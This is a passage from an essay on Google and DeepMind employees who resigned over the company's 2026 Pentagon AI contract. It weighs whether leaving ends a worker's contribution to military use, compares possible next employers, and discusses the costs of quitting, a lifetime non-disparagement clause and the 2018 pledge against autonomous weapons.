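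René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android security, called his resignation "unavoidable" after the Pentagon deal in a farewell note dated 18 May, according to Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He also complained that Google had quietly given up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because its AI models use so much energy. In *Why I’m Forced to Say Farewell* (2026), Mayrhofer recalls that he and his family already had qualms when Google hired him in 2017, because Donald Trump was president, but says that Google was a different company then.

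Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, also objected but was still working there when Turner published his account. When Google signed the deal, he told Business Insider that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and called the contract a "worst-case version" of what employees had feared, according to Ground News' *A Google Researcher Says He's 'Ashamed'*.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she came to object to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel's government. Google says this work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. Liguori calls Israel's war in Gaza a genocide. After returning from maternity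 leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. In April 2026 she signed the letter asking Sundar Pichai to reject classified work.

Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public and began using up her sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. In her letter to colleagues, she objected to much more than military contracts, writing that she no longer expected the company's technology to do society more good than harm and that racing to build general-purpose AI was itself a mistake.

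Two researchers left DeepMind over military work that month. They warned that very fast targeting could undermine human oversight, whatever safeguards Google promised, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, resigned over that company's agreement with the Pentagon.

These departures are few compared with the more than 600 Google employees who signed the letter to Pichai. Others may have left without giving a public reason, so nobody outside the company can count them all.

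### When the objection is to the company

Mayrhofer worked on Android and Liguori on power grids. Both left the company even though neither seems to have contributed much to Gemini, unless the Gemini team used their code.

A transfer could not have helped Liguori, because she was already on the kind of team that a worried Gemini engineer might try to join. She told Breese that she now thinks of her old work as "building the nice face of the devil", meaning that projects such as hers made the company look good while it sold AI to armed forces.

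Lepora and Goodin would probably hold her responsible for very little, since good publicity is a weak and unspecific contribution to a military strike. But her point has some merit. She told Biddle that DeepMind had been a "dream company" for her, partly because of its reputation for research. If projects on clean energy attract talented people, some of those people will end up improving Gemini. Someone who objects to helping the company in this way can avoid doing so only by leaving.

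An engineer who objects to her own technical contribution has more choices. She can stop contributing by moving to a model trained separately from Gemini, if there is a place for her. Liguori stopped by taking leave almost six months before she resigned. But leave runs out, and a manager can refuse or reverse a transfer.

### What a departing engineer leaves behind

A person who resigns stops making new contributions only on her last working day, which may be months after she gives notice. Turner understood that Mayrhofer would serve a notice period from mid-June until August. Someone who spends that time finishing a project or training a successor is perhaps contributing more than usual.

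When a contributor leaves the company, her earlier work stays in the model's weights, and a copy on a classified network keeps running. She normally has no right to make the company remove her work, because an employer usually owns what its staff produce in their jobs.

The work also passes into later models. Her former colleagues may reuse her data and code, or continue training from weights that she helped to produce. They may also train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, which engineers call distillation. Suppose each new model keeps 70% of what her work added to the previous one. After four releases, the share left is

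0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

With four releases a year, about a quarter of her contribution would remain a year after she left. In practice, contributions don't shrink this evenly, because the company might drop a set of training examples at the next release but keep using a good piece of training software for ten years.

If a researcher has published her methods, leaving the company has no effect on who uses them. Hu and colleagues published low-rank adaptation in 2021, and a company can now use it to fine-tune a military model without asking them or knowing where they work. Likewise, if an alignment researcher publishes a better way to reduce unnecessary refusals, military developers can use it too.

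Her employer may also hire a replacement, so the company loses only the difference between her work and his. This affects how much difference her leaving makes, but not whether she is still contributing, because the replacement's work is his own.

### Where to work next

Leaving Google does little to separate a researcher from the Pentagon if her next employer also supplies it. Some of Gemini's best-known researchers left for competitors in 2026. Nusca (2026), in *A sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind*, reports that Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Nusca does not describe either move as a protest.

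Suppose an engineer stops working on Gemini at Google and starts working on ChatGPT at OpenAI. If her move delays Google's next release by 0.2 days and brings OpenAI's forward by the same amount, the Pentagon, which buys from both companies, loses about as much from one as it gains from the other.

| Destination | How new work could still reach armed forces | What to ask before joining |
|---|---|---|
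| Rival laboratory | Through its own military contracts | Which governments use its base model |
| Company without military contracts | Through a new policy or a takeover | How much notice staff would get of a change |
| University | Through published methods or defence-funded projects | Who pays for the research |
| Outside evaluator | Through faults that developers fix after its tests | What developers do with the results |
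| Open-weight developer | Through anyone who downloads the model | Whether any use restriction is enforceable |

Unlike the other rival laboratories, Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts, but it is trying to reverse that and has never objected to military work in general. A pacifist who moved there would have the same problem as at Google, though possibly not right away.

Working for a company with no military customers keeps a contributor's work much further from military use, for as long as the company has none. DeepMind was such a company when Google bought it in 2014, with a promise that its technology would stay out of military use. A product with a narrow civilian purpose is a stronger safeguard than a promise of this kind. A firm that makes software for reading medical scans would have to do a good deal of work before an army had much use for the product, whereas a firm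 with a general-purpose model needs only to sign a contract.

A university is probably the best destination for someone who wants to keep doing research and can choose her own funding. Mayrhofer already had an academic role at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, according to his Google Research profile page, *Rene Mayrhofer*, but most engineers who quit have no professorship to go to. Universities also pay less and have far fewer chips, and their researchers usually publish, so armed forces can use the results. Still, a researcher who publishes is further removed from military use than one who works for a supplier, because she serves no particular customer and anyone can check or criticise her work.

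Outside evaluators don't sell a model, but developers can use their findings to improve one. An evaluator can mostly avoid contributing in this way by publishing whether a model passes a safety test without giving the developer a detailed list of faults to fix. That would also make the test less useful for safety.

Open-weight development is the worst choice for someone who wants to contribute nothing to military applications. OpenAI's open model was already part of a drone-swarm trial, and South Korean researchers trained Alibaba's open model on military doctrine. Open-weight work may suit someone with a different objection, for example that one government could have better AI than the public, because everybody gets the same weights.

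New companies can be hard to classify. Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist until August, left to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nusca reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor and will supply the computing power. If Discovery Loop finds faster ways to train models and Google uses them, Discovery Loop's staff will contribute to Gemini from outside. Whether Google has any right to Discovery Loop's results is not public.

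### The cost of leaving

Someone who resigns gives up her salary and usually any shares the company has promised but not yet handed over. In the United States, a foreign worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, also generally has only up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Resigning is so much harder for some people than for others that it would be unfair to judge two people's convictions by which of them quit.

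Staying can also be hard. Liguori told Breese that she believed in fighting from the inside and had tried it, but the mental toll had become too great.

A person who leaves also loses her say within the company. If DeepMind's staff get a ballot on union recognition, former employees won't be able to vote in it. The workforce may also become less willing to object after she leaves. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 oppose military work, and ten of them resign. If the company replaces them with people who don't mind it, the share of objectors falls from 20% to 10%, which executives who want fewer protests might welcome.

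A contributor who leaves can speak more freely. Turner did not talk to journalists during his internal campaign, even off the record, but published a long, critical account after he left. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The benefit depends on whether the contributor knows something outsiders don't and whether her contract lets her say it.

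### The lifetime ban on criticism

Most of DeepMind's London staff had signed a non-disparagement clause when they joined, which barred them from criticising the company and had no end date. After the October resignations, British colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

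Dozens of employees discussed the clause in a special group, and some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. It was unclear whether Google could have enforced the clause in court, but even an unenforceable clause can deter people from speaking, because few want to fight one of the world's richest companies to find out. Liguori spoke out despite the clause. She said that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but that a possible lawsuit from Google was a different kind of risk.

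In early November, Google said that new employees would no longer face such restrictions after leaving, but it did not change existing contracts. Breese reports that in the same week an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. These changes are the clearest effect of the 2026 resignations so far. They made leaving less risky for other employees but did not affect the Pentagon contract.

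A promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than deleting the clause. Google's managers could change their minds, as they did about the AI principles, so anyone planning to rely on the promise should get it in writing. The promise also doesn't release anyone from the separate duty to keep company secrets.

British law gives some protection regardless of what Google promises. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". Broadly, she must reasonably believe that the information she reveals shows something like a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, and that revealing it is in the public interest. The conditions are stricter if she goes to the press before going to a regulator. A former researcher with evidence that Google had misled a regulator might well qualify. The Act probably would not protect her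 if she simply called the Pentagon deal shameful, because that is an opinion.

### What the 2018 pledge requires

Some senior people have a reason to leave that other contributors lack, because they signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the pledge in 2018. Those who signed promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, trade or use of such weapons. Dean signed it, as did DeepMind and two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg.

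Turner argues that staying at Google is hard to reconcile with this pledge. The company is trying to build the best AI in the world and supplies it to a military that wants autonomous weapons. By his account, the Pentagon asked for more money for these weapons in 2026 than for the Marines. Google has given up its power to restrict what the military does with Gemini, and the people who signed the pledge keep improving the model, which he thinks looks very much like support.

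In Transformer, a publication about AI policy, he gives them three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer stand by it, or quit. He adds that having tried hard to stop the deal wouldn't excuse them, because a pledge should bind people even when keeping it requires sacrifice.

The obvious answer is that permitting a use is different from supporting it. A shop that sells kitchen knives doesn't support stabbings, even though it can't control how customers use the knives. Google's contract doesn't require anyone to build an autonomous weapon, and it includes an unenforceable statement that Gemini should not be used for one without appropriate human oversight. Models like Gemini are also still too large and slow to fly a drone.

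This answer rebuts the charge that everyone at Google is helping to build autonomous weapons. It is weaker for those who signed, because they promised not to support the development of these weapons, which rules out more than building them. The shopkeeper's position changes if a regular customer has announced that he wants to stab someone and the shopkeeper keeps selling him sharper knives. The comparison is still imperfect because the Pentagon has many other uses for Gemini. But Pentagon engineers could use the model to write software for an autonomous weapon, and Google would have no way of knowing. Turner replies that not knowing how the model is used does not remove responsibility.

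His accusation that they have broken the pledge is therefore arguable, but his demand for an explanation is fair. They made their promise in public, presumably wanting people to rely on it, and some researchers may have joined DeepMind because of it. Openly renouncing the pledge would be honest but not quite enough, because those researchers would already have done the work.

The pledge requires much less of everyone else. It doesn't bind an engineer who never signed it, and a signatory could still build models for translating foreign documents or planning supply flights. It also doesn't resolve a pacifist's objection, which covers those uses too.

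Dean's departure ended any conflict in his own case. Turner acknowledges that no public evidence ties it to the Pentagon contract, but he welcomed it as honouring the pledge whatever the reason.

### A few stars or a hundred engineers

Turner had focused on Dean because he believed Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. He argued that AI teams depend heavily on a few people who are very hard to replace, so the threat of losing even one of them could change a contract.

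A rough calculation shows what he needs to assume. If each ordinary engineer's departure delays the next model by 0.2 days once a replacement has arrived, then

100 departures × 0.2 days = 20 days

Losing one star matters more than this if it delays the model by more than 20 days. That seems possible for someone who leads the project, but 20 days is a long delay for one person's departure to cause in a large organisation with good deputies. The comparison also changes if the hundred leave together, because Google would struggle to replace them all at once. If Google replaced none of them, and each had been bringing the release forward by one day, the delay could reach 100 days.

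The protest over Project Maven counts somewhat against Turner's view. Fortune reports that thousands signed the petition and several employees resigned. Google gave up the contract without losing its most famous engineer. But Maven was worth little to Google at the time, and the nine influential engineers who refused to build the air gap may have mattered more than the people who quit.

Google lost several prominent researchers and engineers in the summer of 2026, when Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le joined Dean at his new company. Nusca reports that the next Gemini model was already months late by then, and that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of DeepMind. Investors seem to think that such people matter. There is no sign that Google changed its terms with the Pentagon in response, but there is no public evidence that any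 of them had asked it to, so these departures may not be a good test of whether leaving works. A departure puts pressure on a contract only if executives know that the contract caused it, preferably before they sign.

Better evidence would be a record of a named person telling Pichai she would leave unless the contract included a binding limit, followed by a contract with that limit. Emails of this kind sometimes become public, as those between Anthropic and the Pentagon did in court. It would also help to know what happened when a large group of less famous engineers made the same threat over a contract of similar value. If Google conceded to her and ignored the group, Turner would be right. Retention offers would be weaker evidence, because a company may pay a star millions to stay and still refuse to change the contract.
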